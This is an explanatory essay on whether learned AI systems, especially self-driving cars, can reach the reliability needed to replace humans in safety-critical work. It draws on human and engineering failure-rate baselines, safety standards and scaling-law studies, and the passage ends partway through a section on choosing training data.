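# Can scale, data and reinforcement learning make AI reliable enough to replace people in safety-critical work?

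## What is being claimed, and what would count as reliable enough?

Safety-critical work is work in which an error can kill, injure or cause comparable irreversible harm. Examples include driving, flying an airliner, running a reactor's shutdown system and operating a radiation therapy machine. People and conventional software still do most of this work, but engineers have begun to give parts of it to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote. Most of these are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Such a system's answers are only probably right, and well-informed people disagree about whether that probability can become high enough for the system to replace a person.

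A system that chooses correctly at 99 out of 100 intersections may be a useful assistant to an attentive driver who can overrule it. But if it drove alone through fifty intersections a day, it would make a wrong choice every other day on average. Nobody defends putting that car on the road, but people disagree about whether the methods that achieved 99% can also make the system reliable enough to drive alone.

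In its strongest form, the optimistic position is that neural networks have no fixed minimum error rate above the human level. With more computing power, better data and further training on the remaining weaknesses, their failure rate would keep falling until it dropped below the human one. Human drivers make this somewhat plausible, since a brain is also a network that learned from experience. But even if there is no fixed minimum, the failure rate could fall too slowly for anyone to afford getting it below the human level.

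People who hold this view emphasize different parts of it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, emphasizes scaling, which means enlarging a network along with its training data and computing power. The case for scaling is that errors have tended to fall in a regular way as these grow. The company writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its driving models benefit from the same scaling laws as large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. It also describes a "data flywheel", in which software picks out poor driving from millions of miles a week, other software labels it, and engineers retrain the models and test them in simulation before release.

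Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called FSD, estimated in a January post that safe driving without supervision takes roughly 10 billion miles of training data, the recorded examples from which a system learns. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes his reason, that reality has a "super long tail of complexity". Tesla's cars passed 10 billion miles with FSD engaged that May, but Carscoops reported that an unsupervised version still did not look close. This is stronger evidence against Musk's figure than against the general claim that enough data will make unsupervised driving safe. Because a defender of that claim can always name a larger figure, testing it requires measuring how fast failures fall as the miles accumulate.

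How a system learns from its data also matters. In imitation learning, it copies recorded human behaviour. This suits driving because every human trip is a demonstration, but the system has little to copy in situations the recorded drivers never encountered. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Trial and error with real cars would be dangerous, so developers use a training environment, a simulated or instrumented setting that scores what the system does. Mechanize, a company that builds such environments for office work, gives an AI model a job such as debugging an application and uses a grade for the result as the reward. Mechanize argues in *How to fully automate software engineering* that a shortage of realistic environments will soon be the main constraint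 on this kind of training.

Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at the AI company Anthropic, makes the boldest claim in this part of the case. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is now proof of an algorithm that can deliver "expert human reliability and performance, given the right feedback loop" (Patel, 2025). He added that this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics so far. In both fields, a computer can easily mark an answer and a wrong attempt hurts nobody, so his claim depends heavily on the condition about the feedback loop.

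A strong version of the opposing position is that training lowers the average error, but the remaining failures come from rare and unfamiliar situations that no data set covers. On this view, the same gap in training can also make every copy of a system fail at once, and nobody can show in advance that the failure rate is low enough. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of researchers, comes close to an official statement of this position. The committee compares an accuracy of 97% on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photograph, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), which it gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close that gap.

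Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a member of the National Academies committee, gives the reason in Frueh's article *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025): "Machine learning systems tend to fail when they encounter novelty." The broader problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use. Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that the two match, and the committee writes that both the theory and the algorithms break down when they don't. A physicist who spent years at an engineering research firm makes a comparison with cars in the comments on his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* A car may be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and 10% reliable, or worse, at speed in cold rain, and the second figure can't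 be predicted from the first.

Engineers traditionally address this problem by fixing an operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is approved to work. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, the committee's chair, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers want one model that works everywhere. Waymo does some of both. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, expects advances in AI to widen the company's domains gradually. He says in Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025) that building confidence in the cars' ability to handle any situation in any condition is harder than achieving the technical capability.

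Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and neural network pioneer, has a narrower objection: LeCun is sceptical about language models but optimistic about learning. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's view that almost none of today's AI agents, systems that take actions rather than only answer questions, can predict what their actions will do, and that this might make them dangerous. LeCun proposes using a "world model", a learned system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. In an interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun calls this the only way to build a reliable agent, but makes an exception for language models in coding and mathematics, the same two fields that Douglas named. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, lists industrial process control and healthcare among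 its intended uses.

The committee's denial is also narrower than its headline comparison suggests. It asks engineers to design systems that reach the target even though their learned components cannot, for instance by adding radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) for when a camera-based network misreads a scene. Waymo's cars already carry all three sensors, and a separate layer of software, itself partly learned, checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law. So the optimists' leading example does not rely on a neural network alone, and few people on either side argue that it should. They disagree about how much of the remaining gap in reliability can be closed by learning rather than by other engineering.

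### Failures per what?

Reliability is the probability of performing a task without failure over a stated amount of exposure, in stated conditions. Exposure is whatever one counts failures against, such as miles, flight hours, patients or tasks. Engineers often express reliability in nines. Going from 99% to 99.9% success adds one nine and cuts the failure rate tenfold.

A phrase like "99.9% accurate" is meaningless without a unit. Suppose, for illustration, that a car travels 10,000 miles a year and makes ten safety-relevant decisions per mile. A 99.9% success rate per decision would mean about 100 failures a year, and the same rate per mile would mean about ten. If 99.9% is the success rate per year, the car would fail about once in a thousand years, which is 100,000 times less often than if it were the rate per decision.

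Converting reliability per decision into reliability per trip or per year is simple when failures are independent. If each decision fails with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 99.9% per decision, a ten-mile commute of 100 decisions goes without a failure about 90% of the time. To reach 99.9% over a whole year, *p* must be about one in a hundred million, which is eight nines of reliability per decision. This is why Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving research, describes progress as a "march of nines" in which an impressive demonstration is only the first nine. However, failures may not be independent, because a car that misreads an odd junction once will probably misread it every morning.

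The committee's comparison has the same problem. Its 97% is measured per photograph and comes from a 2019 paper. Its 10⁻⁹ has no stated unit, but the best-known target of that size is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the US aviation regulator. There is surely a large gap, but subtracting one figure from the other does not measure it. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, so one misread frame may do no harm, but an hour of driving contains so many frames that even a tiny error rate per frame could add up. The aviation target also counts only catastrophes, while most wrong labels on a photograph are harmless.

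Two agents with the same failure rate can also differ in how safe they are to use. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable 1% of its tasks, its operators can avoid giving it those tasks, which they can't do if it fails on 1% at random. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and severity of harm separately from accuracy. Dietterich similarly contrasts the average-case accuracy that machine-learning researchers usually report with the worst case that worries safety engineers.

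How low the risk must be is as much a social decision as a technical one. The National Academies committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates in that setting. The same aircraft can face different limits in commercial and military service. Some of the disagreement arises because optimists usually compare a learned system with the person it would replace, while the committee compares it with the best engineered systems in existence, a standard that human drivers miss by a wide margin. A driverless car could therefore be safer than a human driver and still fall well short of the committee's standard.

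### Software without a written specification

Engineers building conventional safety software start with requirements, which state what each component must do and in which conditions. For example, a component might have to deliver a measurement at fixed intervals with noise within a set limit. The engineers then design the component, write the code and test each stage against the document that defined it. When something goes wrong, an investigator can trace the fault to a line of code or a missing requirement.

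Nobody can write such a requirement for recognising a pedestrian, at least not in terms of pixel brightness. Developers instead collect labelled pictures and train a network to predict the labels. The National Academies committee describes the training examples as the specification. If the examples contain no one crouching beside a wheelchair at dusk, the specification has a gap that no document records. The network may also have learned an accidental pattern, such as a background that usually appears behind pedestrians, which works in testing and fails elsewhere. Some standard checks are also less useful. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, but almost any input exercises a whole neural network to some degree, so complete coverage proves very little.

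In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, points out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. She argues that the uncertainty that makes such models creative also makes their performance unpredictable. Her worry is reasonable, but randomness is not quite the problem. A developer can remove most of the variation between runs by always taking the model's most likely output, and the model may then give the same wrong answer every time.

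A probabilistic system can still be reliable. Bearings crack and memory chips flip bits at random, people lose concentration, and the aviation target of one catastrophe per billion hours is itself a probability. Engineers who build high-reliability systems assume that parts will fail and work out how often. If three sensors fail independently, each once in a thousand readings, a majority vote among them is wrong about three times in a million. That calculation requires a known failure rate and separate causes of failure. Engineers can often establish both for hardware, but they usually have neither for a neural network in an unfamiliar situation, and three copies of one network will tend to make the same mistake together.

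### Assistance, remote help and full replacement

Whether a system is reliable enough also depends on what the human still does. In a draft released for comment, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into three levels: assistance to a person, cooperation between person and machine, and "advanced automation", in which the person is either remote or absent. For the question of replacement, it makes more sense to combine the first two levels and split the third.

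A system that assists a person can be fairly unreliable, because safety depends on the two together. But that only works if the person keeps paying attention. Cummings's group had people drive in a simulator for four hours and found that their brain activity dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving themselves. Success at assisting may also be weak evidence that a system can work alone. Waymo uses the term "false summit" for the plan of improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs the driver, because only driving without a human in the car exposes the situations that a human would have handled without noticing.

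Replacement under remote help removes the person from the driver's seat but keeps a remote operator available. The system no longer has to resolve every situation, but it must detect the ones it can't resolve and stay safe until an operator responds. That is a different skill from driving well, and it makes the system dependent on its operators. Cummings says that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited for their remote operators.

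Full replacement means that nobody is available to help. Cummings says no self-driving car has reached that point, because every one on the road today has remote operators. The driving record, the optimists' best evidence, is therefore evidence about replacement with remote help. It applies most easily to jobs in which the machine can stop and wait when the right action is unclear, as a car usually can but an aircraft on final approach cannot.

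## How reliable are the people and systems doing this work now?

The record that a learned system would have to beat depends on the job, and each industry counts failures differently. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, counts police-reported crashes in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) and estimates more recent deaths in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts accidents worldwide, from costly tail strikes to crashes that kill everyone on board.

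Nuclear control rooms have no comparable public count, so analysts use estimates. SPAR-H, a method Gertman and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005, assigns a starting error probability to each routine action and each diagnosis of a plant fault, then multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress. For medicine, Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) combined three studies of US outpatients to estimate how many adults a year receive a wrong or late diagnosis despite available evidence for the right one.

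The usual benchmark for engineered equipment is a reliability target. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the target used in civil aviation. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in settings such as chemical plants and railways, sorts their protective functions into four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the limits for each level.

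| Who or what | Failure counted | Rate or target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drivers, 2025 | Death | 1.10 per 100 million miles (one per 91 million) | NHTSA |
| US drivers, 2024 | Police-reported crash | One per 533,000 miles | NHTSA |
| Airlines, 2025 | Accident | One per 760,000 flights | IATA |
| Airlines, 2021–2025 | Fatal accident | One per 5.6 million flights | IATA |
| Control-room operator, routine action | Error | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 200 under extreme stress | SPAR-H |
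| Control-room operator, diagnosis | Error | 1 in 100, or 1 in 20 under extreme stress | SPAR-H |
| US outpatient care | Diagnostic error | About 1 in 20 adults a year | Singh and colleagues |
| Airliner equipment (target) | One catastrophic failure condition | Under one per billion flight hours | International Federation of Airworthiness |
| IEC 61508, level 1 (target) | Dangerous failure | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | Engineers Ireland |
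| IEC 61508, level 4 (target) | Dangerous failure | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | Engineers Ireland |

The crash figure makes human drivers look safer than they are. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund. The National Safety Council (NSC) estimates that 13.1 million crashes happened in 2024, while police recorded 6.18 million. Most crashes also involve more than one vehicle. The 6.18 million crashes involved about 10.9 million vehicles, so each vehicle was in a police-recorded crash roughly every 300,000 miles. That rate is a fairer comparison for the crash rate of a company that reports every crash its cars are in.

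The averages also hide large differences between places. In the first quarter of 2026, Mississippi had more than three times as many road deaths per mile as Massachusetts. Over five years, African airlines had about fifty times as many accidents per flight as North Asian airlines, although they flew more turboprops, whose global accident rate is nearly four times that of jets. A developer who claims to have reached "the human level" therefore needs to specify which people and places the comparison uses.

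### Why equipment has to be so much better than a person

The billion-hour target applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so they limited each condition to a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, writes that the number was chosen "arbitrarily", but some division is necessary. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025. Assuming an average flight of two hours, allowing each condition one accident per ten million hours would permit about 770 of these accidents a year worldwide, instead of about eight.

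Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, there is about one death per three million hours of driving in the US. That is about 330 times the rate that aviation allows for a single failure condition, but only about three times the rate it allows for all of an aircraft's systems together. The second comparison is closer because a driver does the whole job, but it is still imperfect because one aircraft accident can kill hundreds of people.

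The levels of IEC 61508 apply to a single protective function. In the standards body's overview, IEC (2022), one such function opens a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. If a plant without protection would kill someone once every ten years, adding a function that fails on one demand in 80 reduces that to once every 800 years. An operator who makes one error in a thousand routine actions would fall on the border between levels 2 and 3, but would only reach level 1 when diagnosing a fault under extreme stress. Level 4 allows a failure rate between a hundredth and a tenth of the operator's routine error rate.

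Equipment standards are this strict mainly because every copy of a design shares its faults. A tired driver's mistake affects one stretch of road, but a design fault is present in every aircraft of the type and can go unnoticed until the conditions that trigger it occur. The IEC distinguishes random failures, which come from parts wearing out, from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in specification, design or maintenance. It cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the specification was the main cause of 44%. More than 60% of the failures were built into the system before it went into service. A learned system's errors are mostly systematic in this sense, so the equipment standard suits it better than its resemblance to a human driver might suggest.

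That standard has limits. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not let anyone claim fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours for a system in continuous use. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability calculation because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine a probability. The agency asks for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. This exemption is a weak precedent for a learned system that replaces a pilot, because the system would be in use on every flight, whereas an escape slide matters only after something else has gone wrong.

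### People reach high reliability in teams

The airline safety record depends on much more than pilots. Two pilots fly an airliner together and work through checklists, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and investigators look for the causes when something goes wrong. Many European breast-screening programmes similarly have two radiologists read each mammogram.

Suppose that one pilot enters a wrong altitude once in a thousand times, and the other misses the mistake once in ten. The wrong altitude then gets through once in ten thousand times, which neither pilot could achieve alone. Now suppose that software replaces the first pilot and makes the mistake once in five thousand times. If the remaining pilot stays as alert as before, the errors that get through fall by four-fifths. But if the pilot comes to trust the software and misses half of its mistakes, as many errors get through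 as with the original crew. If the airline removes the second pilot as well, twice as many get through, even though the software makes one-fifth as many mistakes as the pilot it replaced.

People in these jobs also do more than the task in their job description. A co-pilot can land the aircraft if the captain collapses, and a second radiologist may remember that the clinic's scanner has been malfunctioning. A test that compares the software with one person on one task will not measure what is lost when that person is replaced. Adding the software to the existing team avoids these losses but does not replace anyone.

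### Average, attentive or team?

A regulator could therefore require a learned system to match the average human, a sober and attentive human, or the human team. For driving, the choice is mostly between the first two, because most drivers have no colleague beside them. In an airliner or a screening clinic, replacing the whole team with a system that only matched the average individual would make the work less reliable.

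The average driver is the easiest of these to measure, but the average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones. Alcohol-impaired crashes accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024. Leaving them out lowers that year's rate from 1.19 to about 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. This slightly understates the rate for sober drivers, because it still counts the miles drunk people drove.

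Distraction is harder to subtract, and no real driver is attentive all the time. Waymo's researchers therefore built a simulated driver that is always attentive, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". They fitted its reaction time to recordings of real drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. After that reaction time, it brakes hard, and swerves if that helps.

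*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with Waymo's software. The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers excluded trucks, faster roads and other cases that Waymo's service did not cover. In simulations of 72 crashes, they then replaced 91 drivers with the software. Of those drivers, 52 had created the danger and 39 had to respond to it.

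Waymo's software avoided each of the 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who started it. A car that obeys speed limits and traffic lights won't repeat a crash that began with someone ignoring them, so the 39 cases in which the software replaced the responding driver are a better test. In three of these, another vehicle hit the car from behind and nothing would have helped. In another 20, ordinary cautious driving avoided the collision. The other 16 needed an emergency manoeuvre, and the researchers compared the software with NIEON only in those. The software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while NIEON avoided ten and removed 84%.

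A difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The software had the lower injury risk in all six cases where it or NIEON crashed, which is somewhat stronger evidence, although all six involved someone turning left across the vehicle's path. As Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, NIEON also starts each emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison covers reactions but not the ability to avoid emergencies. Humans had caused every crash in the set, and a machine may fail in ways that no human does. All four authors worked at Waymo. They first released the study in 2022, so the results describe the software of that time.

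Waymo uses NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, as the pass mark in its own tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company can make the mark stricter or looser by changing the model's reaction time, much like choosing a different percentile of human drivers.

A United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping contains two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car had cut in, replacing the real driver's braking with each model's. One model generally reacted late and crashed in three cases where the real drivers had not. The other braked much earlier than people do. The selection favours the humans, because an event counts as a near-crash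 only if the driver avoided the crash, so no model could avoid more crashes than they did. Even so, the two models behaved very differently, and an automated car could pass when compared with one and fail when compared with the other.

### How safe is safe enough?

The IIHS study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. If that holds up, the best system already crashes less often than the average driver, but a regulator still has to decide what to require of the next company.

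The best-known argument for a low safety bar is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They modelled US road deaths in 500 possible futures, comparing releasing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over the following decades. The argument is strong if early release doesn't slow later improvement, because it saves people who would have died during the wait and causes no extra deaths afterwards. But if a few shocking deaths led governments to ban the cars for years, waiting might have saved more people.

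The public seems to want a wider safety margin. In a Chinese survey, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) found that people would tolerate self-driving cars if the cars were about four to five times as safe as human drivers. This is probably partly because most people think they drive more safely than average (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), so a car that is only as safe as the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

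That belief may be right for a sober driver, though. A car 10% safer than the 2024 average would have about 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles, against roughly 0.83 when nobody involved is drunk. A sober person who switched to it could be in more danger, while a drunk one would be much safer. The benefit therefore depends on whose driving the car replaces, and an individual passenger can't tell from a national average of lives saved whether they would be safer. Scanlon and colleagues cite Kalra and Groves's result but prefer the stricter comparison with an ideal driver, partly because it gives engineers something to keep improving towards.

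A further objection is that a system that reduces total deaths may still kill people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose that driverless cars cut deaths by a tenth but sometimes fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair, whom almost any human driver would have seen. Wheelchair users would then face a new danger that they never agreed to. This objection matters more as the share of people killed outside vehicles grows. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up 38% of US road deaths in 2024, up from 20% in 1996.

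Shifting harm in this way doesn't have to rule a technology out. Early airbags killed some children and small adults who would otherwise have survived. Carmakers redesigned them while they went on saving many more people, but the redesign depended on someone noticing who was dying. A sensible rule would require lower total harm and check each exposed group separately, so that a large gain for passengers could not hide a new risk to pedestrians.

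## How far do larger models and more data cut failures?

Whichever safety margin a regulator chooses, a developer has to estimate what reaching it will cost. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the errors of many networks of different sizes. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *aC*⁻ᵇ + *k*

*C* is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *L* is the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the recorded answers. *a* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent *b* sets how steeply it falls. The constant *k* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Researchers also fit the formula with hours of data or the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) in place of *C*.

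If *k* is zero, the formula is a power law, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor divides the loss by another fixed factor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made this pattern well known and reported no sign of departure from it at the largest scales tested. Optimists find a power law encouraging because the loss keeps falling as compute grows, but each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

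### The price of a nine

Suppose a system's failure rate, and not only its loss, falls as a power law in compute, with exponent −*b* and no constant term. Cutting failures tenfold then takes 10^(1/*b*) times as much compute, because raising that number to the power −*b* gives one tenth. The compute needed rises steeply as *b* gets smaller.

| Exponent *b* | Compute to halve failures | Compute for one nine | Compute for three nines |
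|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 10³⁰ times |

A car that crashes once every thousand miles would have to become 300 times more reliable to match human drivers, who have roughly one police-recorded crash per 300,000 miles. If *b* is 0.5, that takes 90,000 times the compute, which is expensive but imaginable over a couple of decades. If *b* is 0.1, it takes about 6 × 10²⁴ times the compute, which is infeasible.

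Language models' loss falls very slowly with scale. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) puts the exponents between 0.05 and 0.10 and calls this regime unsustainable. But loss is a poor stand-in for failures. It averages over every word, including many that nobody could have guessed, so a small drop in loss may go with a large drop in the mistakes that matter. A driving network can also lower its loss by predicting ordinary lane-keeping a little more precisely, without avoiding any more crashes. Researchers therefore have to measure driving failures directly to estimate how much more data and scale it would take to cut them tenfold.

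### What the constant does

If the constant is above zero, the failure rate can't fall below it. Suppose that a system fails 1% of the time, that 0.2 percentage points of this is the constant, and that *b* is 0.5. Reaching 0.3% means shrinking the other 0.8 points to 0.1, which takes 64 times the compute. Reaching 0.21% takes 6,400 times the compute. No amount of compute can reach the next nine, a failure rate of 0.1%.

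A constant term in the loss can be hard to see early on, because the shrinking term is much larger. In the formula that Succi and colleagues use, with an exponent of 1/3 and a constant equal to 1% of the starting loss, the constant becomes the larger term after about a million-fold increase in scale. Anyone who then fitted a pure power law to the nearly flat curve would find a tiny exponent. Succi and colleagues conclude that scaling is unsustainable whether the curve is described by a constant or a tiny exponent. The distinction still matters to a safety engineer, because changing what the system can sense may lower a constant.

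Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, explains where such a constant could come from. Every task has a "reliability ceiling", *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the input and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount of that uncertainty the input removes. No model of any size can exceed this ceiling, because processing an input cannot add information that the input lacks. Majumdar divides the shortfall from perfect reliability into a part that further information would remove and a part that is permanent because the right answer is a matter of taste. Medical diagnosis has only the removable kind, since more tests can help.

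Driving seems to belong in the same category as diagnosis. If a parked van hides a child, more training won't let the car's camera see the child, though a sensor with a different view might. But the car may still avoid hitting the child by slowing down, even if the network can't predict whether the child will run out. A minimum rate of prediction errors therefore doesn't imply an equal minimum rate of crashes.

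Other errors persist for less clear reasons. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) tracks how well vision-language models, which answer questions about images, do on individual questions as compute increases. It labels 5,392 cases "ceiling-bound". In 85% of them, accuracy was still below 20% in the top quarter of the compute range. Larger models might eventually get these cases right, but engineers who see only a smooth average can miss them.

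### Waymo's scaling study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, is the largest study of scaling in driving. It used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, all by human safety drivers. The networks received five seconds of a scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The input was a map, the state of the traffic lights and the positions of nearby objects, with no camera images, so we can learn little from the results about errors in recognising what is on the road.

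The researchers trained 84 networks, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute, the highest more than 100 times the lowest. At each level they compared larger networks trained on fewer examples with smaller networks trained on more. The best network size grew as *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples as *C*^0.44, where *C* is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples.

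For the same compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. This helps a car, which has to run its network many times a second, but it also means driving needs more data for each unit of compute. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because people mostly drive straight ahead, so a network needs many hours of driving data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

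Lower loss is only useful if the car also drives better. In an open-loop test, a network plans a path through a recorded scene, and researchers measure how far the plan departs from the human driver's path. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next, so a small steering error can grow into a large one. Baniodeh and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in simulation, giving each network a route and letting it drive for 30 seconds at a time among replayed and simulated road users. As compute rose, the number of failed runs fell, closely following a power law plus a constant. This is good evidence for the optimists, because most of the training had only taught the networks to predict traffic.

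This is much weaker evidence about crashes. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. A larger network could therefore fail less often by matching the human's progress more closely, without causing fewer collisions. The researchers also chose the scenarios to be interesting and varied, so the count can't be converted into failures per mile. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that the range of compute they tested is too narrow to establish a power law for driving failures.

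The loss data also curved away from a straight power law, and adding a constant made the fit significantly better. The networks may have been approaching a limit set by the inherent unpredictability of traffic. The researchers think the more likely causes are limited data, overlap between training examples and the sparse description of each scene, all of which a developer could fix. If they are right, the constant is specific to this experiment, and other Waymo networks may already have a lower one.

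Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, makes the bolder claim that developers can begin "to know with certainty" that larger models and more and better data will improve performance. The study found steady improvement over the range it tested. But with a constant in the formula, errors could keep falling forever without getting low enough to reach the next nine of reliability.

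Data and onboard computing power may be less of a bottleneck than these results suggest. Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, so they cover the study's 5.6 million miles within a few weeks. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that a network learned as much from ten miles of other road users' movements as from two or three miles of driving by the company's own drivers, although Waymo's cars had recorded both. To work within the onboard computer's limits, Waymo trains a large "teacher" network and then a small "student" to copy it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that students trained this way have much better scaling laws.

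### Results from other developers

An NVIDIA study, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. The researchers trained networks to turn camera images directly into a planned path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured how far the car's planned position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver actually went.

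The error fell with an exponent of about 0.4 toward a constant that more data would not reduce. Without that constant, cutting the error tenfold would take roughly 300 times the data, but the constant was 54% of the error at 16 hours. Going from 16 to 8,192 hours cut the error by about 42%, and on the fitted curve unlimited data would cut the remainder by only about 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving on their best result by 1% would take another 4,000 hours of driving, and improving on it by 5% another 273,000.

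Much of this flattening came from the size of the network. When the researchers roughly doubled the size of the part that processes images, the larger network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the error that the smaller one reached with 8,192. The constant in one network's curve reflects the limits of that network and should not be treated as a limit on learning.

In closed-loop tests on two simulated highways with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data. Enlarging the planning part of the network didn't help. Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to imitation learning. A small error puts the car somewhere a human driver would not have been, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover.

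The two studies differ in too many ways to show why Waymo's networks kept improving and NVIDIA's did not. For instance, NVIDIA's networks trained on real camera images but then had to interpret simulated ones, while Waymo's received object positions. Huang, Wolff and colleagues got a result closer to Waymo's in *DriveGPT*. They trained networks with up to a billion parameters on more than 100 million human demonstrations, found that more data and more compute both helped, and used their model to plan a real car's path through city streets.

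In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what a network learns as its training data grow. They trained imitation networks on up to about 80,000 short scenes published by Waymo. Performance in closed-loop simulation followed a curved power law that approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. They then trained simple classifiers to read, from a network's internal activity, where it predicted nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later.

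With more data, the networks became better at ignoring distant vehicles that didn't matter, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When Jeon and colleagues corrected the internal prediction, the planned path became safer, so the late prediction was at least part of the problem. More data from ordinary driving had mainly taught the networks about ordinary traffic, which suggests that developers should consider which scenes they add as well as how many.

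### Choosing the data

A simple model explains why. Suppose the *k*th most common driving situation has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−*α*). If *α* is small, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare situations together make up a large share of driving. A network's *D* random training examples will include only situations with a frequency above about 1/*D*, which are roughly the *D*^(1/*α*) most common. The share of driving made up of rarer situations therefore shrinks in proportion to *D*^(−(*α*−1)/*α*).

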